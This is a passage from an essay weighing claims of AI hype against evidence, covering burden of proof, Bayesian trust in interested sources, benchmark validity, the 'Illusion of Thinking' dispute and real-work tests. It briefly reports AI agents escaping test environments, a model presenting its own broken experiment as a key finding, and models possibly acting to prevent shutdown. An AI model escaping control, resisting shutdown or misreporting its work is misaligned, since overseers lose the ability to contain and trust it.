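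A general charge is still possible. Researchers could take every performance claim that five large AI companies made in a given year, ask ordinary readers what they understood by each, and have specialists compare those answers with the evidence available at the time. They might find that a third of the claims led readers to overestimate what the product could do. That conclusion would be less exciting than "AI is overhyped", but it would be based on evidence. Critics who don't want to do all that work can make a narrower charge, as most successful critics already do.

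### Huemer and a reply

The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in "Is AI Over-Hyped?" that AI is overhyped. *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype* replies that AI is underhyped overall, but that people are "hyping the wrong stuff" by talking too much about plagiarised art and AI's use of water and electricity, and too little about the chance that AI will transform the world and bring faster economic growth than ever before.

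The two conclusions may not conflict. People could be exaggerating what present products do, as Huemer says, and underestimating what later systems will do, as the reply says. The complaints about water and art are claims about harm, so if they are exaggerated, they are alarmism in Intemann's sense rather than praise for the technology. Showing that they are "mostly bogus", as the reply calls them, would remove some bad arguments against AI, but it wouldn't show that AI will be more capable than people expect.

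Some people can overhype AI while others underrate it on the same evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years. A commentator who calls the transformation certain overstates that chance, and a finance minister who never considers it understates it. One of Huemer's section headings is "It Couldn't Very Well Be Under-Hyped". Prominent people do already say that AI will end disease or kill everyone, and it is hard to think of a bigger claim, but the biggest claims don't determine how seriously everyone else takes AI. The reply is only that there is a "real, non-trivial chance" of an upheaval soon, so it can't refute someone whose complaint is about the commentators.

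The reply's argument about future ability is specific enough to examine. The length of the tasks AI can perform had been doubling roughly every seven months and had reached tasks that take a person hours. The number of AI models that could be run had been growing 25-fold each year. The reply argues that with "a few more doublings", AI could replace any human researcher, and that even if it then stopped improving, it would be as if the world's population of researchers were growing 25-fold a year.

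Three doublings from a four-hour task take 21 months and reach a 32-hour task, or about four working days. Reaching a month's work, or 160 hours, takes a little over five doublings, or about three years. Reaching a project that would occupy a researcher for a full year takes about nine doublings, or a little over five years. So even if the trend holds, a few doublings aren't enough to replace researchers who plan and run projects that last a year or more. This delays the conclusion more than it refutes it, since five years is still very soon for a change of that size.

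The second half of the argument has a larger gap. Twenty-five times as many researchers wouldn't produce twenty-five times as much progress if they all had to wait for the same laboratories, computers or clinical trials. Anthropic's own estimate for Mythos is that making its staff four times as productive would speed up research by much less than a factor of two, which suggests that the shortfall could be considerable. The reply needs an estimate of this shortfall to establish how fast the economy would grow.

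It also says that AI will probably upend the world even if it takes 40 years rather than 5. That may be true, but such a long timeframe makes the charge of underhyping hard to assess, because someone who expects little from AI before 2035 and a great deal by 2060 agrees with the prediction. To have a real disagreement, Huemer and his critic would have to pick the same ability, date and audience. They could ask, for example, how much economic growth the American public expects AI to add by 2035, and whether the evidence supports a higher or lower figure. A survey could answer the first question, but they would have to argue about the trends to answer the second.

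## Who has to prove what, and how far to trust interested sources

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But Jones (2026) wrote in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*: "Evidence to back up the claim? None." The socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit", as Phillips records.

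Neither the warning nor the dismissal gave ordinary readers much they could check. When that happens, each side tends to say the other has the burden of proof. But even if one side has a duty to supply evidence, the other side's view is not necessarily the one to hold by default.

Whoever makes a claim should usually supply the evidence for it, especially if they also control that evidence. An AI company has the model and the test records, while outsiders have only what it chooses to publish. Jones complains that companies keep their datasets secret and can't explain how their models work, so the public can't reasonably be expected to disprove their claims. The same duty applies to warnings as much as to promises, and Coxon should have given his readers reasons as well as confidence.

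Critics owe evidence too if they do more than suspend judgement, and Seymour asserted that there was no risk at all.

### Extraordinary claims

Critics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad counts a claim as extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning it was implausible before anyone considered the particular evidence for it. He applies this to the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve their own intelligence faster and faster until they far surpass humans. Some advocates have in mind a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person.

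Growth on that scale is unusual. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in just under eighteen months, and then approaches infinity. Thorstad warns against projecting such curves. In 1960, researchers fitted such a curve to the world's population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026.

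Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Another reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

Diminishing returns need not slow AI progress, because better AI could also do more of the research. Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability doubles the amount of research AI does. The doublings then speed up if each needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slow down if each needs more. Thorstad's own example, computer chips, is well below that threshold. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about every two years while research productivity fell eighteenfold, so each doubling took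 only about 14% more research than the one before.

The weaker part of that argument is the assumption that research grows in step with ability. The philosopher David Chalmers defended something similar by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, weather prediction and protein folding.

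Thorstad concludes that people should give the singularity hypothesis little credence until its advocates produce much better arguments. This is reasonable for the hypothesis as he states it. But he gives no figure for the prior probability, so it is hard to tell how much evidence would be enough. Critics can't extend his conclusion to AI in general, because he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and says that some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration.

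In a later interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complained that advocates of the singularity hypothesis retreat to weaker versions of it when challenged. The complaint is fair if they still draw the original conclusion. But a weaker version might also matter a great deal. Millions of AI systems, each about as clever as a good scientist, could transform research even if none was a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

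### Turning the burden into a number

Holden Karnofsky made the defenders' case in *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would be able to do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science by 2036, and about a 50% chance by 2060. He admitted that he had at first found such forecasts too wild to believe without very good arguments. He then looked for simple ways of thinking about the subject that could justify this reaction by making the forecasts improbable from the start.

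One of them starts from the number of centuries in human history. Karnofsky had suggested a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important, but most centuries can't be the most important. Even after allowing for how early we live in a possibly very long history, he got a prior of only about one in a thousand.

Another is based only on how long people have been trying to build such an AI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a classic method for this kind of problem, the chance of success within the next *m* years after *n* years of failure is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). If the attempt began in 1956, there had been 65 years of failure by 2021, and the rule gives a 15/81 chance, or about 19%, of success by 2036. The more careful analysis that Karnofsky relied on gave 8% by 2036 and 13% by 2060.

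Bayes' rule shows how much evidence each starting point requires. The odds on a claim after new evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 13% to Karnofsky's 50% requires a likelihood ratio of about 7, while moving from one in a thousand to 15% requires nearly 180. These are priors for different claims, but they show why people who agree about the evidence can disagree about whether anyone has met the burden of proof. Calling a claim extraordinary is therefore an incomplete argument unless the speaker says roughly how improbable the claim was to begin with, and why.

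Karnofsky also answered the objection that enthusiasts have always said transformative AI was close. The review he cites found that expectations of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems" built for narrow purposes. If so, there was one main wave of failed forecasts about human-level AI, which is a reason for caution but not for a massive burden of proof. Karnofsky disclosed that Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then helped run, had produced both the review and the 8% estimate.

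Defenders add that "it will stall" is also a prediction, and that a long trend makes continued progress the default expectation. Someone who predicted in 1995 that computer chips were about to stop improving needed a reason, while someone who expected another few years of progress could point to the record. Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how far ahead a trend can be extended. If a trend has lasted for ten doublings and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will last for three more is 11/14, or 79%. For nine more, about the number the reply to Huemer needed to reach year-long research projects, it is 55%, and for thirty it is 27%. A critic who says that progress will stop next year therefore has the burden of proof, but so does a defender who extends the curve for decades. These estimates leave out other things people usually know, such as whether there will be enough electricity.

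### How much evidence is enough

Intemann's account of hype relies on a judgement about how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that scientists can't avoid such judgements. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided the evidence is strong enough. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

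Rudner argued that scientists who report only a probability and leave the decision to others still have to accept a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports that figure. In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), Heather Douglas found similar choices at earlier stages of research. Pathologists studying the effects of dioxin on rats disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours raised the risk that regulators would be too strict, and leaving them out raised the risk that they would be too lenient.

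In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but can't replace evidence. A critic who distrusts a company can reasonably demand a stricter test of its product, but the distrust isn't a reason to think the product would fail it.

For a practical decision, the standard of evidence can be calculated. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which is acting on the claim when it is false, and *M* the cost of a miss, which is ignoring the claim when it is true. Acting is a mistake only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. The expected cost of ignoring the claim is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the case when

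*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose an AI company says its new model can break into an ordinary hospital's computers without expert help, and suppose the evidence so far makes this 25% likely. A pension fund is considering buying the company's shares, which are priced as if the claim were true. If the fund bought them, it would lose $40 million if the claim were false. If it stayed out, it would miss a $10 million gain if the claim were true. A health regulator is deciding whether to order hospitals to update their software at once. The updates would waste $50 million if the claim were false, but prevent $950 million of damage if it were true. All these numbers are invented.

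| | Pension fund: buy the shares? | Regulator: order the updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $40 million | $50 million |
| Cost of a miss | $10 million | $950 million |
| Threshold | 80% | 5% |
| Expected cost of acting, at 25% | $30 million | $37.5 million |
| Expected cost of not acting, at 25% | $2.5 million | $237.5 million |

The fund should keep its money and the regulator should issue the order. They have the same evidence and the same view of it, though they may appear to disagree about the company. If a journalist asked whether the claim was hype, the fund's manager might well say yes and the regulator no.

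Unlike the pension fund, a venture capitalist who could lose $1 million or make $19 million has a threshold of 5%, the same as the regulator's. Such investors can sensibly put money into claims they think are probably false, so their spending is much weaker evidence of what they believe than defenders sometimes assume.

The formula also explains why some people take small probabilities of catastrophe seriously. In Häggström (2025), *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, a taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Refusing is right if death is at least 99 times as bad as a five-minute delay. Axios similarly points out that almost nobody would tolerate Hubinger's 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

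The comparison is helpful, but the taxi passengers know more than the public knows about AI. They can see the bridge, and they know they would lose little by waiting. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People also disagree about how much harm slowing AI down would do, since a long pause might delay medicines as well as disasters. If ignoring a true warning would do enough harm, the formula favors acting on almost any story, so anyone who relies on it has to defend the probability too. It makes a better case for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as more testing, than for those that require a lot and are hard to undo.

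### The cost of saying too little

If underestimating AI can have serious consequences, critics can also do harm by making it sound weaker than it is. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher then at New York University and later at Anthropic, argued this in "The Dangers of Underclaiming", first posted in 2021. He thought many of his colleagues were so keen to resist hype that they had begun to make false or misleading claims about what language technology couldn't do.

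One of Bowman's examples was a well-known 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. The experiment was sound, but other researchers kept citing it as evidence about the current state of the field after newer systems had learned to handle the distractions better. Bowman also warned about tests built from questions that researchers had chosen because a particular model got them wrong. A low score on such a test is weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

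He gave two reasons why this matters. Researchers who wrongly claim that AI can't do something lose the credibility they need when they warn about real faults, such as bias in software that screens job applicants. And people who underestimate the technology won't prepare for what it may do later.

Critics could reply that companies have far more money for publicity, so somebody has to counter them. This is a good reason for critics to spend their time checking optimistic claims rather than pessimistic ones, but it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence for a failure than for a success. The hospital regulator needs an accurate probability whichever side has the larger advertising budget. Bowman's argument supports equal standards for judging evidence, but it doesn't imply equal thresholds for acting, which depend on how bad the mistakes would be.

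### Doom as advertising

Many critics would say all this takes the companies' warnings too much at face value. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly criticizing academics and journalists who accepted a company's boasts about its power without checking them, then called that power sinister instead of wonderful.

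Critics now also call the industry's own warnings hype. Seymour argues in Jacobin that insiders who say their work could end humanity are also saying that it is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies like Anthropic warn of danger and then raise tens of billions of dollars. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before an expected share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took the post for either a public-relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Jones suspects that companies also call for regulation to burden their rivals with costs.

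Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". He argues that if AI can wipe out civilisation, customers will assume it can manage their email. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. In 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* also accepted that Elon Musk and other wealthy alarmists might be sincere, and that the movement's thinkers weren't wrong just because they came from an obsessive online community.

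Critics who grant this are mostly talking about the effect of the warnings rather than the motives behind them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to both points in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that whether executives can raise money by talking about danger has a little bearing on how far to trust them, but none on whether the danger exists. They add that they and others were warning about advanced AI years before today's companies existed.

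Seymour also makes an argument about the technology itself, which is that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. When researchers say a model has a "goal", he argues, they are only summarising the regular behaviour that its engineering produces. He says people who predict doom then treat this summary as a real cause that could generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This is a good criticism of loose language, but it doesn't remove the danger. Seymour accepts that describing a model as having goals predicts its behaviour well in a range of tests. If a model reliably acted to prevent its own shutdown, its operators would have a problem whether or not it had a goal in any deeper sense.

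Jones relies more on the industry's record. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Musk promised about fifteen years ago that people would walk on Mars within ten. These failures are a reason to distrust confident technologists, but they are poor evidence about AI risk, and Hubinger's ten years have barely begun. Jones also says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If that means no evidence at all, it is too strong. Axios reports that models have become much better at speeding up AI research, though this falls well short of a runaway process. Jones accepts that AI could pose "serious risks" by helping to build bioweapons or attacking infrastructure, so Jones's complaint is about exaggerated predictions and round numbers.

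### An odd way to sell a product

A common reply to the advertising theory is that companies don't normally promote their products by calling them dangerous. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport tells the story to mock the AI companies, but it also shows why the warnings are puzzling as advertising. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant's answer that scaring customers isn't a problem "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises".

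Merchant's answer works for some disclosures but not others. Catching fire makes a truck worse, but being able to break into hospitals makes a model more impressive to many buyers. Companies also publish faults that make a product look worse. Anthropic published the Firefox rerun in which Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time, which is hard to explain as a boast. Other admissions are in between. Phillips writes that after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had also escaped during tests. Such admissions suggest both that the models are capable and that the companies can't control them.

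The advertising theory also predicts that companies will sound most alarmed when they have the most to gain. Sam Altman's statements, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention, don't fit this prediction well. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, as head of a company with a famous product, he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns but left this one out. Coxon, too, said that executives soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spent years ridiculing predictions of doom, and Meta still found plenty of money for AI.

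None of this shows that the warnings are correct. Phillips notes that many people with no stake in the industry are also worried, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. But Bailey was warning about the banking system, not human extinction. Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that there was perhaps a 15% chance of AI killing everyone. Khan had nothing to sell, but she wasn't an AI expert either. People without a financial motive are easier to believe when they report what they know, but it still matters how they know it.

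### What an announcement is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to decide how much to trust a source that stands to gain. If the earlier claim about hospital computers was 20% likely before the company said anything, its odds were 1 to 4. This figure and those that follow are only illustrative.

If the claim is true, there is, say, a 95% chance that the company will announce it. But the company wants attention and its staff are optimistic, so there is a 70% chance that it would make the same announcement if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is 95/70, or about 1.4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises the probability from 20% to about 25%, the figure the pension fund and the regulator were using.

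Now suppose independent testers try the model on realistic hospital systems and publish the results, using a test that would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability that the claim is true from 25% to 86%. A fail lowers it to about 3%. Either result would change a decision, because the fund should buy the shares after a pass and the regulator can drop the order after a fail.

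| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 20% |
| Company's announcement | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| Then a pass in the public test | 90% | 5% | 86% |
| Or a fail in the public test | 10% | 95% | 3% |

A company's motive can normally, at most, make its announcement worthless as evidence. If the company would say the same thing with a probability of 95% whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 20%. A critic therefore can't conclude that the claim is false just because "they would say that anyway." For the announcement to count against the claim, the company would have to be more likely to make it when the claim was false. This can happen when a company could easily prove something but only talks about it, and listeners may then reasonably conclude that it has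 no proof. But in that case the evidence is the missing proof, and the company may have a good reason to withhold it, for example if publishing the details would help hackers.

The same arithmetic applies to critics. Jones's article first appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI's harms. Suppose a campaigner would call the company's claim hype 90% of the time if it were true and 98% of the time if it were false. Hearing the charge should then lower a listener's belief in the claim only from 20% to about 19%. To lower it much more, the campaigner has to point to a failed test or other evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were true.

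An interested source can still be very informative when it says something it would rather not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model deletes users' files by mistake, and that the company would admit this fault 30% of the time if it existed and mistakenly report it 2% of the time if it didn't. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises the probability of the fault to 79%. This is why people were right to take Anthropic's 4.4% more seriously than a press release. A warning that AI could kill everyone doesn't deserve the same extra trust unless it goes against the company's interests, and Merchant and Serazio dispute that it does.

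Several announcements may also be little better evidence than one. Coxon and Hubinger had worked at the same company and had presumably seen much of the same research, so if one of them had misread it, the other might well have made the same mistake. Their statements therefore aren't two independent pieces of evidence, though a writer for Fortune (2026) thought that Coxon's "authoritative confidence", together with Hubinger's quick agreement, underscored the gravity of the situation. Resigning, or giving up money to speak freely, is good evidence that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong.

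How much a check should change anyone's mind depends on who designed it. Suppose the company chose the hospital systems and the rules, so that a false claim would pass 40% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that the claim is true from 25% to only 43%. When a computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof, the author's motives hardly matter. Most claims about AI fall between these two cases, and deBoer's complaint that enthusiasts have abandoned "even the most minimal evidentiary standards" is fair when people treat an announcement as if it were the test.

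## Evidence about what AI systems can do

Announcements are weak evidence, so judging whether a claim about AI is hype requires something better. The most common kind of better evidence is a benchmark score, which is easy to quote but often hard to interpret. Samples of real work are closer to what employers care about, though people have to judge the results. A computer-checked mathematical proof leaves almost no doubt that the result is right.

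The kinds of evidence above are in rough order of how much each can establish, from least to most. But the most certain evidence is also the narrowest. For example, we can learn more about whether AI can run an office from a messy trial in an office than from a perfect proof.

### What a benchmark score measures

OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed some other models' scores after publishing it. The ExploitBench score of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from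 a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. For a while, the page also showed altered mathematics scores for Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which made Astra's lead look bigger.

The change to Sol's hacking score reduced Astra's lead, so not all the edits favored the new model. But Sol had two scores on one test, and the higher was about twice the lower. A score applies to a model at a particular setting, so readers can't compare it with other scores unless they know the setting.

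Even an accurate score may not reflect the ability a test is supposed to measure. How well a test measures that ability is called its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring method that together stand in for something more abstract. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It gives a model thousands of school arithmetic problems and counts the answers that exactly match the correct ones. A high score is good evidence that the model can do school arithmetic, but weaker evidence that it can reason mathematically, and weaker still that it can reason in general.

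Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them recent and none later than 2024. The reviewers recorded how many followed some basic good practices:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
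| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, so two tests of "reasoning" may measure different things. A test can work well even if its designers never defended it, so the review doesn't establish that half of all benchmarks are invalid. The review also left out tests that companies publish outside conferences, including many of those in product announcements.

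A benchmark with poor validity can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, and a model could lose marks for the layout of a correct answer. On the other hand, AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score there wouldn't predict how well a model calculates with large numbers.

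Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, and it can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Scores also dropped significantly when researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K. This can happen without any cheating by developers, because people copy popular questions all over the web, and methods adjusted for years to do well on one test become fitted to it. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that makes copies of the test easy to spot in training data. A critic who suspects contamination can check for it by writing new questions.

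Models can also be right for the wrong reasons, as BERT was. The Yale Review describes a neural network that was very good at recognising malignant skin lesions in photographs. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions, and nobody could have learned this from its accuracy figure.

A newer problem by late 2026 was that the best models were getting close to full marks. When two models both score 98%, the test is little help in telling which is better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Combining many tests into one index helps a little, but it hides differences in particular skills. Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the index kept by Epoch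 AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. But on software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Failures that were measured badly

Critics often cite tests that models fail, and these need the same care. The Yale Review describes one in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190 with or without the detail about size, yet every model did substantially worse on problems with additions like this. The design is good because the researchers changed only one thing, and it shouldn't have affected the answers. But they would have to give people the altered problems too before concluding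 that the models reason worse than people. The extra details might also mislead people, because anyone who has sat a school exam expects every number in a question to be there for a reason.

Several of the same researchers started a much bigger argument in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. To avoid contaminated benchmarks and precisely control each problem's difficulty, they gave four kinds of puzzle to "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

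On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Gary Marcus asked in the title of a post whether these results were "a knockout blow for LLMs".

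The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen posted a few days later with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. It made three objections:

- *Output limits.* The models had to write out every move, and a model can only write so much. Some of them even remarked that they were stopping to save space.
- *Unsolvable puzzles.* In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking certain rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can do it, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing.
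- *The form of the answer.* When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, instead of the moves themselves, the models did well.

Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. Its objection about unsolvable puzzles is still correct, and it is serious because a model that gave up on an impossible puzzle was right to do so.

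The objection about output limits can account for only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, then the limit of about 64,000 tokens leaves enough room for twelve disks (4,095 moves) but not for thirteen (8,191). But the models were already failing at ten disks, which needs 1,023 moves and only about 10,000 tokens, so something other than the limit must have caused those failures.

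Part of the explanation may be ordinary slips. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and it reached the goal. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without an error only about 36% of the time. Most people would do worse with a pencil and no chance to check their work, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't think.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. But once the group removed the impossible river crossings, the models easily solved versions with more than a hundred pairs. So the Apple experiment showed that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure without running a program, but not that their reasoning was an illusion.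 That weakness may hardly matter to anyone who can let the model write and run code.

### Samples of real work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work its own staff do, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The markers used the list of requirements they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why good benchmark scores may not carry over to a job: benchmark designers usually want to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train for the test.

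In October 2026 the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They may have met the easier requirements, so this score could overstate how close they were to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models it was testing. A careless reader of that report would have been misled, which is arguably worse than getting no report.

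*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) followed up in November with newer models. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to check its own work won't fix these problems.

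"None on any task" leaves out a basic chart-making task that Epoch had already dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once a model can do them, models will always fail most of the tasks that remain. The finding is accurate for those tasks, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI can't do any of Epoch's work. Epoch is also a small organisation with unusual jobs, and its staff were in effect judging whether a model could replace them.

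The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Its designers collected real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and asked people to compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Some of the improvement may come from better supporting software rather than better models. Both figures still circulate, and a reader who commented on Epoch's October results cited 2.5% as the best performance. That was true when the index came out, but it is about a sixth of Fable 5's result.

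Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis built a test covering eleven fields where they expect AI to be worth the most, including chip design, law and finance (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). They deliberately left out others, such as insurance and real estate. The best model scored 12%.

| Test | What counts as success | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Correct answer to a research-level problem | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |
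| Epoch's staff tasks, November 2026 | Work that meets the standard for an employee | No task, by any model |
| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a paid professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| GDPx | Difficult tasks in eleven valuable fields | 12% |

A defender could quote the top row and a critic the bottom row, and both would be reporting real results for 2026 models. The scores differ mainly because of who chose the tasks and what they were looking for. Test designers who want to compare the best models have good reason to pick tasks that most of those models fail, so Bowman's warning about low scores on such tests applies here too. The tests may also be unsound. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, found flaws in three and lacked the information to judge the other four.

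### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* avoids several of these problems. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest questions they could think of that had a definite answer nobody could guess or look up. The team kept questions that AI could solve, because they wanted a fair sample of the calculations physicists do, not a set chosen to make AI fail. A world expert could typically solve each of the fifty questions in about a day or less.

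One problem is to calculate a quantity called the Page time in a model of a black hole in a four-dimensional universe. Physicists had already published a similar calculation for a five-dimensional one. To solve the problem, a person would have to find that paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them numerically and handle the points where they break down. One of the physicists who wrote the paper needed about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, an error an expert would notice at once.

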